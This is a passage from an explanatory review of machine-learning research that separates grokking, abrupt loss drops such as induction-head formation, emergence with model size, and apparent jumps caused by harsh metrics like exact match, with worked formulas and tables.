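A network that starts with a norm above this range can quickly fit its training data without generalising. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the norm. If the norm starts at w₀, the range lies around w_c, and weight decay has strength γ, then

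norm after time t ≈ w₀ × e^(−γt), so the wait ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

For a network that starts at twice the right norm, the wait before it generalises is about 0.69/γ, so halving the weight decay γ doubles the wait. Liu and colleagues confirmed this in a small network trained to imitate another one. The time to generalise was inversely proportional to γ, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on γ.

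Researchers also produced grokking on data where it does not normally occur. With 1,000 images of handwritten digits instead of the usual 60,000, and larger starting weights, a network fitted its training images quickly but generalised much later. With film reviews and starting weights six times the usual size, a network fitted its training data within 100 steps but did not begin to generalise until around step 1,000, and its improvement was less sharp than in arithmetic tasks. Keeping the norm of the weights small throughout training almost eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task.

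Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that the norm matters only indirectly. In what researchers call lazy training, the parameters w move so little from their starting values w₀ that the network's output f on an input x is nearly a linear function of the change:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how the output responds to each parameter at the start of training. These responses act as the network's features, and in lazy training the network learns only how to combine them. Because these features come from random starting values, they may be good enough to fit the training data but poorly suited to the task. In rich training, or feature learning, the features change. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it fits the training data lazily and learns useful features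 only later.

Their simplest example is a network that learns a quadratic function of D input numbers. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. For 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 examples versus 100. If the number of examples is between the two, the network can generalise only after it has learned features.

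Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. Raising the constant lengthened the delay, and lowering it made grokking disappear. When the constant is large, tiny changes in the parameters are enough to fit the data, so training stays lazy for longer. The method worked on the transformer and addition task that Nanda and colleagues had studied, and on Liu and colleagues' handwritten digits. The digits experiment didn't change the starting weights, which suggests that large starting weights cause grokking because they too make training lazy. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) supports this general explanation with a mathematical analysis of both regimes.

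Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network to add modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm increased. This rules out a shrinking norm as the general cause, but Varma and colleagues' theory could still hold for networks that do use weight decay. The two ideas fit together quite well, because slow feature learning would explain why the general circuit forms late, and efficiency would explain why it replaces the memorising one.

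### When the softmax runs out of digits

Kumar and colleagues' examples of grokking without weight decay were shallow networks trained on squared error, the squared difference between the output and the target. But Nanda and colleagues' networks, which were trained on cross-entropy, never grokked without weight decay or some other restraint. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that rounding errors were preventing those networks from grokking.

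A network converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^(logit) for each answer by the sum of these terms over all answers. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and the correct one's logit is 25 higher than every other. If the terms are scaled so that the correct answer's is 1, the other 112 add up to about 0.0000000016. The standard 32-bit number format holds only about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds the sum of all 113 terms to exactly 1. The loss and the correction for the right answer then both become exactly zero. When this happens for many training examples, the network stops learning.

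The logits become this large because, once every training answer is right, scaling them up lowers the cross-entropy loss by making the network more confident in the same answers. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation, the updates pointed largely in the direction of the existing weights, so they mostly scaled up the outputs.

They tested the explanation by replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly: x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. Networks that had been stuck at chance on 40% of the modulo-113 addition table now grokked without weight decay, and their weight norm rose substantially as they did. When the training set was large enough, higher numerical precision also let networks improve for longer before they stopped.

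To see whether the scaling caused the delay as well, Prieto and colleagues removed it from the updates. If θ is the list of all parameters and g is the gradient of the loss, their method uses only

g − ((θ · g)/(θ · θ)) θ

which is the part of the gradient at right angles to the current weights. One network trained this way reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps, with no period of memorisation first. On this account, weight decay helps because it pulls the weights back along the direction in which cross-entropy is inflating them.

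The experiments make a strong case that rounding errors explain why some networks never grok. The case that scaling fully explains the delay is less convincing. Under squared error, an output that overshoots its target increases the loss, so endless scaling brings no benefit. Kumar and colleagues' networks still generalised late under squared error, which late feature learning explains better.

Whether a network groks modular addition also depends on how the numbers are encoded. Networks in these experiments usually receive each number as a long list of zeros with a single 1, which makes individual pairs easy to memorise. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead, training and held-out accuracy rose together.

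### The newest theories and the remaining conflicts

Theorists have since calculated the delay exactly in simplified models. In the model of Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, each of n training examples has one weak but perfectly reliable feature and d features of pure noise. The network quickly uses chance patterns in the noise to fit most of its training data, while its use of the reliable feature grows slowly. If there are fewer noise features than examples and no weight decay, the delay is proportional to

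1 / (2 × (1 − d/n) × ε)

where ε is the strength of the reliable feature. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, this comes to 500 units of training time for ε = 0.01 and 50 for ε = 0.1. The delay also grows with the logarithm of 1/θ₀, where θ₀ is how much the network uses the reliable feature at the start. The model proves that grokking does not require weight decay, though the reliable feature is there from the beginning, and a real network has to discover it.

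Weight decay lengthens the delay in this model, and too much of it keeps the network from ever reaching the target accuracy, because it holds back the reliable feature. Liu and colleagues found the reverse, and Kim (2026) agrees with them in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*. Kim analyses linear models in which some changes to the parameters have no effect on the training predictions, so only weight decay acts on them. When weight decay is weak, the delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where β is the momentum (how much of the previous update carries over into the next), η is the step size and λ is the strength of weight decay. Delays in modular addition followed this scaling. The two results are compatible, because weight decay speeds up generalisation when the obstacle is a leftover memorised solution and slows it down when the obstacle is a useful feature that has not yet grown.

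The disagreement about the weight norm is harder to settle. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a delay that depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the norms before and after generalisation, much as in Liu and colleagues' formula. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), all three normal runs grokked, but none of six did when the researchers froze either the norm or the weight decay. They conclude that a falling norm is necessary but not sufficient for grokking under AdamW, a widely used training method. Yet Kumar and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues both observed grokking with a rising norm. Six runs of one training method can't establish a general rule, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between norm and delay as well documented but the causal link as unclear.

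Holding the norm steady does not always prevent generalisation either. With plain gradient descent, Prieto and colleagues' right-angle updates barely change the norm, and the network generalises almost immediately. Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated grokking by fixing the norm at a small value. The size of the fixed norm may explain the difference. A network held at a small norm has less room to memorise, whereas one frozen after memorisation has inflated its weights may be unable to move away from its current solution.

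## How does grokking differ from emergence with model size?

Researchers test for grokking by training the same network for longer, and for emergence with model size by training a larger network. A jump in one experiment is not evidence of a jump in the other.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines grokking by two moments in a single run. Training accuracy first reaches some high threshold, such as 99%, at step t_train, and held-out accuracy first reaches it at step t_test. The network groks if

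1 ≪ t_train ≪ t_test

where ≪ means "is much less than". The ratio t_test / t_train measures the delay. In Power and colleagues' division experiment, the ratio was about 1,000. If the two accuracies rise together, the ratio is close to 1 and the network has not grokked, however late or steep the rise. Zhao sets no minimum ratio, and the ratio changes with the chosen threshold, so there will be borderline cases.

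Grokking is defined without reference to model size, while size-based emergence compares only finished models and so leaves out training time. The table also includes abrupt loss drops, which people often mistake for grokking. The loss falls suddenly during training in these cases too, but the network has not memorised its training data first.

| | Emergence with model size | Grokking | Abrupt loss drop |
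|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Parameters or training compute | Training steps | Training steps or tokens |
| Held fixed | Ideally the data, the number of tokens and the training method | The network and its training set | The network and its source of text |
| Models trained | At least one for each size | One | One |
| Repeated data | Usually little | Yes, often thousands of passes | Not required |
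| Just before the rise | The smaller models do poorly throughout | Near-perfect on training examples, poor on held-out ones | About equally weak on training and held-out text |
| Test of the claim | Train a larger model on the same number of tokens | Train the same network for longer | Save more checkpoints around the drop and compare training with held-out loss |

### Sudden learning without memorisation

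The best-known abrupt loss drop comes from induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a text has already contained "Mrs Dursley", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". It relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that records which token came before each token, so a standard one-layer transformer can't form an induction head.

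In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured how much a model benefits from more preceding text by subtracting its average loss on the 500th token of a passage from its average loss on the 50th. This difference was under 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and stayed there for the rest of the run. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. During the same period, induction heads appeared and the overall loss curve had a visible bump.

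The changes in individual predictions fit this explanation. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Olsson and colleagues also tested the cause directly. When they removed induction heads from small models, extra context helped much less. When they changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head, one-layer models also showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier. For the largest models, they had only about 15 checkpoints each and did no removal experiments, so that evidence is correlational.

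Olsson and colleagues compare this change to grokking because both happen during training. But their models never saw the same training data twice, so they had no fixed set of examples to master first and no long gap between training and held-out performance.

A plateau before a sudden drop in loss is not enough to identify grokking either, because the plateau can come from a partial solution rather than memorised answers. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer plateaued after learning to pick at random between the two labels in its prompt, instead of among all five possible labels. Its loss then fell suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces another small transformer to 19 adjustable quantities, three of which make up the induction head. Training only those three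 produced very similar behaviour, with the induction head forming slightly sooner.

Grammar can also arrive suddenly. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, from three different seeds. Each time, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. They tracked two things during the drop:

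- **Internal structure.** They measured how often specialised attention heads picked out the word that another word depends on grammatically, as "old" depends on "dog" in "the old dog barked". This rose abruptly at the start of the drop.
- **Grammatical judgement.** They used BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score. Accuracy on BLiMP turned upward later in the same drop.

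Chen and colleagues tested whether the first change caused the second by penalising the network for attending to grammatically related words. This prevented both abrupt rises. After 100,000 steps, the penalised models scored 67% on BLiMP, against 74% for normal ones, and their loss was 2.02 instead of 1.77. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but guessing would score 50%, so the penalised models had found another way to make many of the judgements.

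Unlike the training of Olsson and colleagues' models, a full BERT run repeats its books and Wikipedia articles many times. But each step covers about 131,000 tokens, so the drop came after 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens, roughly the first pass through the text. The loss was still high at that point, and BERT had not memorised its training data.

### When size and training length grow together

Developers usually give larger models more training tokens. In a family trained on 20 tokens per parameter, going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters also raises the training data from 140 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens. If only the larger model has an ability, a plot against compute can't show whether the ability required the extra parameters or the extra training.

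Some model families avoid this problem. The Gopher models with 7 billion and 280 billion parameters both trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the larger model's higher score on MMLU, the exam-question test, can't be due to a longer run. The smaller model might still have improved with more training, so its lower score could mean either that it was too small or that its training stopped too early.

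Researchers can separate the effects of model size and training length by training several sizes of model on the same data and testing checkpoints saved throughout each run. Comparing different sizes after the same number of tokens shows the effect of size, and following one size through its run shows the effect of training length. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) did this in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* with OPT, a family of language models from Meta. They used six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two worked examples in each prompt, and plotted the average accuracy in several ways.

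After training on the same number of tokens, larger models did better. At equal compute, smaller models did better, except for the very smallest. This is because a larger model uses up the same compute on fewer tokens. By the 6ND rule, training a 13-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, a total that a 175-billion-parameter model reaches after 22 billion tokens.

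When Xia and colleagues plotted accuracy against perplexity on held-out text, the curves for different model sizes largely overlapped. A small model trained for longer and a large model trained for less time had about the same average accuracy when their perplexities matched. In this model family, size and training length seem to affect average accuracy mainly through their effect on perplexity.

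They separately examined six tasks on which the finished models improved suddenly with size. Accuracy on these tasks rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.08. But within individual training runs, the scores rose smoothly, apart from a lot of noise. The jump between finished models could therefore come from comparing only a few end points on a continuous curve.

Xia and colleagues found no phase change in anything they examined. This is consistent with the work on induction heads, because the jump Olsson and colleagues found was over by about 5 billion tokens, less than 2% of an OPT training run. A sudden change that early is easy to miss without closely spaced checkpoints.

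The OPT study has other limits. It covers one model family and only multiple-choice tasks, and an average over 74 tasks can hide a jump in one of them. A checkpoint from the middle of a run also performs worse than a model whose training was planned to end at that point. Finally, two models with equal perplexity can still behave differently. Xia and colleagues generated text designed to suit the 125-million-parameter model better than the 30-billion-parameter one, and the models' predictions on this text matched their general perplexity less closely.

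### Does grokking happen in real pretraining?

Language models mostly train on text they have not seen before, so they have less opportunity than the networks in grokking experiments to memorise their training data before they generalise.

Xia and colleagues found one pattern that somewhat resembles grokking. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model got steadily worse at predicting certain held-out tokens as training went on. Larger models also got worse on those tokens at first, but then improved. They describe this as overfitting followed by better generalisation, but have no explanation for it. They did not show that the models had mastered a training set before the improvement began.

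The most direct claim comes from Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They studied OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, called experts. At 10 evenly spaced checkpoints, they measured the loss on samples of the pretraining text and the accuracy on a benchmark for each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. Because the raw checkpoints were poor at following instructions, they gave each one some light extra training before the benchmark.

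Li and colleagues count a training passage as memorised once its loss falls below a threshold and stays within 0.05 of its final value. They count a benchmark question as learned once the model answers it correctly at nearly every later checkpoint. They group passages by when the model memorised them and questions by when it learned them, and match groups with similar content. In the four matched pairs they plot for mathematics, accuracy on the questions rises sharply some time after the loss on the matching passages has levelled off. The delay is longer for passages memorised later.

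They call this local grokking because each group has its own timing. They also state that global grokking, in which the model memorises most of the data together and later learns most test questions together, "cannot be found in LLM pretraining".

Local grokking does not meet the original definition for several reasons, starting with what it counts as "memorised". Li and colleagues chose the loss thresholds so that 20–25% of the passages would qualify before the final checkpoint. To check whether this choice mattered, they tried thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0 on the chemistry data. At those losses, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of only 14–22%, whereas a network that had memorised a passage would have a loss near zero. OLMoE also trains on most passages only once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage may level off before the model has reached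 it. Good performance on a passage the model has not yet seen would normally be called generalisation, not memorisation.

Grouping questions by when the model learns to answer them also helps create the leap. Suppose a researcher selects all the questions that a model begins to answer reliably at the seventh checkpoint. The group's average score will jump then, even if accuracy on the whole benchmark rises gradually. Matching passages to questions by similar content also does not show that learning those passages led to those answers. And the benchmark tests a different task from next-token prediction, so the delay is not a gap between training and held-out examples of the same task.

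Li and colleagues' evidence about the model's internal workings is more interesting. After the loss on a group of passages had levelled off, OLMoE increasingly sent related passages through similar sequences of experts. This similarity tracked benchmark accuracy, with absolute correlations of at least 0.92 in all four areas. But Li and colleagues used at most 10 checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun its lasting rise, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. This is good evidence that a model keeps reorganising after its loss on some text has settled, but it doesn't establish that the model had memorised that text first.

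### How to tell the cases apart

Three checks are enough to classify most reported jumps:

1. Find out what each point on the graph represents. For checkpoints from one run, go to step 2. For finished models of different sizes, go to step 3.
2. Compare training and held-out performance just before the rise, using examples of the same task. If the network was near-perfect on the training examples and poor on the others, and later became good on both, it grokked. If it was about equally weak on both, the rise is either an abrupt loss drop or ordinary gradual learning, depending on how steep it is.
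3. Compare the models after the same number of training tokens, then train the smaller ones for longer. If a smaller model catches up, the ability did not require the larger size.

Here is how four of the cases come out:

| Case | What the points are | Before the rise | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division modulo 97 | Checkpoints | Nearly 100% on training entries, poor on held-out ones | Grokking |
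| Induction heads | Checkpoints | Little benefit from extra context, on text that is always new | Abrupt loss drop |
| Gopher on MMLU | Finished models with equal training tokens | About 25%, the same as guessing, at 7 billion parameters | Emergence with size at 300 billion tokens; longer training of the small model is untested |
| OLMoE on mathematics | Checkpoints | Moderate loss on training text, unreliable answers on the benchmark | Late improvement, but not grokking by the original definition |

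These checks identify which kind of experiment produced a jump, but not whether the jump would still appear with a different metric, which is a separate question for all four cases.

### Grokking as an explanation for size thresholds

The shared vocabulary makes it easy to use evidence about one phenomenon to explain another. Chen and colleagues use "breakthroughs", "phase transitions", "breaks" and "emergence" interchangeably for sudden changes. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) discusses grokking under the heading "Generalization and Emergence of Abilities". It describes grokking correctly, but a reader could easily take the heading to mean that larger models gain their abilities by grokking.

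Steele and Katz (2026) make the connection more directly in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*. They list Power and colleagues' work among the theoretical explanations of emergent abilities, and say that their own results are consistent with phase transitions, though their range of models is too small for a firm conclusion. They tested four finished models, from different families and with different architectures, on puzzles that required combining facts from different documents. An 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model working alone solved 33% of the harder puzzles, while an older 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model solved 7%. Steele and Katz attribute the smaller model's advantage to better training.

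They also fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores, which put a threshold at around 50 billion active parameters (those the model uses on any one token). None of their models used more than 13 billion, and the fit relied on a result from earlier literature for a 70-billion-parameter model. They call the estimate highly speculative. Even a precise threshold would not be evidence of grokking, because they examined no training checkpoints, so they could not see whether any model had memorised first and generalised later.

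Havlík counts grokking as a form of emergence and concludes from it that adding parameters can't be the only cause of emergence. That conclusion follows, but there is much weaker support for Havlík's claim that grokking also occurs in large language models. Havlík cites work by Li and colleagues as evidence, and the way they define memorisation makes that evidence less convincing.

Neither argument shows that grokking caused any of the jumps between smaller and larger language models. To show that, researchers would need checkpoints from both models. These would have to show the larger model getting its training examples of a task right well before it could handle new ones, while the smaller model, after the same amount of training, had still only memorised its examples.

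## How can a choice of metric turn steady progress into an apparent jump?

A language model can improve steadily at choosing each token of an answer while the share of answers it gets completely right stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this accounts for many of the rises that Wei and colleagues had classified as emergent. They name three causes that can combine: a metric that distorts the error rate per token, a test set too small to measure low scores, and too few large models to show the shape of the climb.

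### From the loss on a token to the score on an answer

The argument has four steps:

1. As the number of parameters N grows, the average loss per token on the answers falls as a power law, where a and β are positive constants:
   L = a × N^(−β)
2. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, so the model produces the correct token with probability
   p = e^(−L)
3. Exact match requires every token to be right. If an answer has K tokens, each with the same chance p, and errors are independent of each other, then on average
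   exact match ≈ p^K
4. Token edit distance counts the wrong tokens. If the model's answer has the right length, then on average
   edit distance ≈ K × (1 − p)

Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration. The argument works for any smooth rise in p. For an answer of ten tokens, the two scores compare like this:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Loss per token | Exact match (p¹⁰) | Edit distance (10 × (1 − p)) |
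|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three errors from a typical answer but adds only about 11 points of exact match, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors and adds 80 points. An increase of one percentage point in p adds about 0.02 points of exact match at p = 0.5 and about 4 points at p = 0.9.

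Exact match is discontinuous only for a single answer, which scores either 0 or 1. Averaged over many answers, it is a smooth function of p, almost flat when p is low and steep when p is high.

K also depends on the tokenizer. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), the answer 147 has K = 1 for models that treat it as one token and K = 3 for a model that splits numbers into digits.

### Thresholds and partial credit

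Multiple-choice accuracy is harsh in a different way, because it gives no credit until the correct option is the most probable one. Suppose a model facing two options raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51. Its score on that question goes from 0 to 1, while the squared gap between the probability and 1 shrinks only from 0.26 to 0.24.

In the general case Zhao describes, each question has a hidden score that changes gradually as models grow, and the benchmark reports the share of questions whose score is above some threshold. Accuracy jumps if nearly all the questions cross the threshold at about the same model size, but rises gradually if they cross at very different sizes.

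This does not fully explain curves that stay at chance and then rise. Suppose a model is at chance on a two-option test, and the correct option's lead over the wrong one follows a bell curve across questions, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Shifting every lead by 0.02 in favour of the correct option would raise accuracy from 50% to 58%, so steady growth in the average lead would show up in accuracy right away. Accuracy would stay flat and then rise only if the average lead stayed close to zero, relative to the spread, until the models were fairly large.

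Averaging different kinds of questions can also hide progress. Zhao points out that the overall score can look stagnant if a model gets worse on easy questions while improving on hard ones. Suppose a test is half easy and half hard, and we give it to three models of increasing size. They score 60%, 50% and 50% on the easy half and 20%, 30% and 50% on the hard half. Their overall scores are 40%, 40% and 50%, although progress on the hard questions started with the second model.

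Wei and colleagues found that some rises persisted under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU is itself a sharp metric, so these rises may still come from the metric. BLEU multiplies the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. A three-word answer identical to the reference scores 0, because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and a related metric called ROUGE-L-Sum both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for example from 5% to 10%.

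### Zero correct out of a hundred

A low exact-match score is also hard to measure. If a model's true accuracy is 0.1%, the chance that it gets every one of n questions wrong is 0.999ⁿ:

| Number of questions | Chance of scoring zero |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

Even a model with a true accuracy of 1% would score zero on 100 questions more than a third of the time. Models that scored zero would all sit at 0% on a graph, and the first model with a visible score would seem to have gained the ability suddenly.

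Schaeffer and colleagues call the smallest difference a test can show its resolution, which is 1 divided by the number of questions. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used 2,000 problems for each arithmetic task, which gives a resolution of 0.05%. A test of that size would usually detect an accuracy of 0.1%, but measuring that accuracy to within about a tenth of its value would take around 100,000 problems.

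Edit distance can distinguish a weak model from one that guesses with far fewer questions than exact match needs. A model that gets each token of a five-token answer right a quarter of the time has an exact-match accuracy of about 0.1% and an average edit distance of 3.75. If each token is one digit, random digits would average 4.5. With 100 questions, the typical error in the measured average is about 0.1, so the difference would be easy to detect, even though both models would probably score zero on exact match.

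### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic. They used the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

They made three predictions:

- Rescoring the same outputs with edit distance should show smooth improvement with size.
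- Larger test sets should show that even the small models beat chance on exact match.
- Longer answers should lower exact match roughly geometrically, as p^K does, and raise edit distance roughly in proportion to length.

All three predictions held. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed near zero for smaller models and rose sharply for larger ones, while edit distance improved gradually on the same outputs. With more test problems, every model scored above chance.

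The rescoring is strong evidence that the small models had some arithmetic skill that the original graphs did not show. It is weaker evidence that the skill improves smoothly with size, because it covered only four model sizes, and the largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest.

### Which metrics produce the jumps on BIG-Bench?

Other model families with claimed emergent abilities were not open to the public, so Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed published results on BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if abilities really appear suddenly, the jumps should show up under any reasonable metric, whereas jumps created by the metric should cluster under a few strict ones.

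They searched for jumps with an existing formula. For a list of scores y₁, y₂, … from models of increasing size,

emergence score = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbours)

The sign is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest score. The formula gives a large value when the total rise is much bigger than a typical step from one model size to the next. Scores of 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 65% give a value of 63, while an even climb from 5% to 65% in four steps gives 4.

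At most five of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks showed possible emergence. The score used to detect emergence can only suggest it, so Schaeffer and colleagues also checked hand-labelled cases from Wei's list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. Those cases involved only four metrics, and over 92% of the cases used either multiple-choice accuracy or exact match.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the two metrics are. If they were the preferred measure for 90% of all BIG-Bench tasks, their 92% share of the emergent cases would mean very little. Schaeffer and colleagues do not report how common they are, but they note that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways and that the other metrics showed no emergence. This is better evidence because it compares metrics on the same tasks.

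"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compared metrics directly using the LaMDA models' public outputs. It picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, and when it rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

However, the Brier score has the same weakness as the loss on multiple-choice questions. It can improve just because larger models make less extreme guesses, so some of the smooth improvement may be unrelated to the ability being tested.

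Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some steep rises may be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million). Anyone who searches that many combinations for striking curves is likely to find some.

### Producing jumps in image networks

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in networks that work with images. If harsh metrics cause jumps, they should be able to create them there, so they tried it in three kinds of network:

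| Network and task | Ordinary measure | Harsh measure |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, on small colour photographs | Average squared error, which fell smoothly with size | Share of images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff |
| Transformers that classify handwritten characters from many alphabets | Accuracy on single characters, which rose with size | Share of sequences with every character right |
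| Convolutional networks, an older design for images, that classify handwritten digits | Accuracy on single digits, which rose smoothly with size | Share of groups with every digit right |

In all three cases, the harsh measure produced a curve that stayed low and then rose steeply, much like published examples of emergence. The autoencoders' curve resembled one from a BIG-Bench task about the periodic table, and the transformers' curve resembled one from MMLU, a test made up of exam questions.

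These experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to create an apparent jump. We wouldn't say that an autoencoder had gained a new ability just because its error on many images fell below 0.003. But the experiments can't show that metrics caused the jumps in language models, because a sudden change in the model could produce the same graph.

The claim became more cautious between versions. The May 2023 preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", while the final version calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

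In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer drew the broader conclusion that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The three tests show that researchers can redraw known results as smoother curves, but they don't establish this broader claim, because Schaeffer and colleagues did not use small models to forecast a larger model's score.

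### How steep can the rise be?

Schaeffer and colleagues do not work out how much larger a model has to be to go from mostly wrong to mostly right. The calculation below is not in their paper, but it follows from their formulas. Putting the first three steps together gives

exact match = e^(−K × a × N^(−β))

Exact match is 10% when K × a × N^(−β) equals 2.303, the negative logarithm of 0.1. It is 90% when the same expression equals 0.105. The expression therefore has to shrink by a factor of 21.9, which means that N has to grow by a factor of

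21.9^(1/β) = e^(3.08/β)

Neither K nor a appears in the result, so the exponent β alone determines how steep the rise is on a logarithmic axis.

| Exponent β | Growth in parameters needed to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 0.076 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ times |
| 0.35 | about 7,000 times |
| 0.5 | about 480 times |
| 1 | about 22 times |
| 1.34 | 10 times |
| 2 | about 5 times |

The first two exponents come from scaling laws for ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.076 for the whole loss, and the corrected Chinchilla law has about 0.35 for the part that depends on model size. With either exponent, exact match would rise far too slowly to look like a jump. Even with β = 0.5, a tenfold increase in parameters could raise exact match by at most about 40 percentage points. For exact match to rise from 10% to 90% with ten times the parameters, the loss on the answers would have to fall with an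 exponent of about 1.3.

That is possible, because the loss on one kind of answer can fall much faster than the average loss on all text. But then the metric alone can't explain the jump. Slides for a 2026 Stanford reading group on the paper set the exponent to 10 to show how abrupt the curve can look. With that exponent, a model needs only 36% more parameters to go from 10% to 90% accuracy, but the loss per token also falls extremely fast.

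On a logarithmic axis, longer answers shift the rise in accuracy to larger models without making it steeper. If the answer is K times as long, a model needs K^(1/β) times as many parameters to reach the same accuracy. With β = 0.5, a five-token answer needs 25 times the parameters of a one-token answer.

Longer answers can still look more abrupt on a chart that covers a limited range of sizes. Suppose that β is 0.5 and the loss per token is 1 for a model with 1 billion parameters:

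| Parameters | Exact match, 1 token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 10 billion | 73% | 21% | 4% |
| 100 billion | 90% | 61% | 37% |

The one-token column begins partway up its curve, so it looks like ordinary progress. The ten-token column includes the flat part at the bottom, so the ability seems to be missing at first and then to appear. At 10 million parameters, exact match for one token would be about 0.005%, so a chart that went down that far would show the same flat start.

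The constant a also affects where the rise happens, and it can differ greatly between model families. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved 12% of two-digit additions. On a different set of simple additions, *Modular Arithmetic* reports accuracy of 100% for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, 99% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 98.5% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and some matter more than others:

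- **Independent errors.** Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false. If errors cluster in the same answers, exact match is higher than p^K. For example, a model that gets 90% of ten-token answers perfect and every token of the rest wrong has p = 0.9, but its exact match is 90% instead of 35%.
- **Equal difficulty.** Some questions are harder than others, so they reach a given accuracy at different model sizes. This normally makes the average rise more gradual. Positions within an answer differ too. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) tested Llama 2 models on 592 × 392 = 232,064. They confidently got the first digit right, which depends on the size of the whole product. The last digit is a separate problem that needs only 2 × 2.
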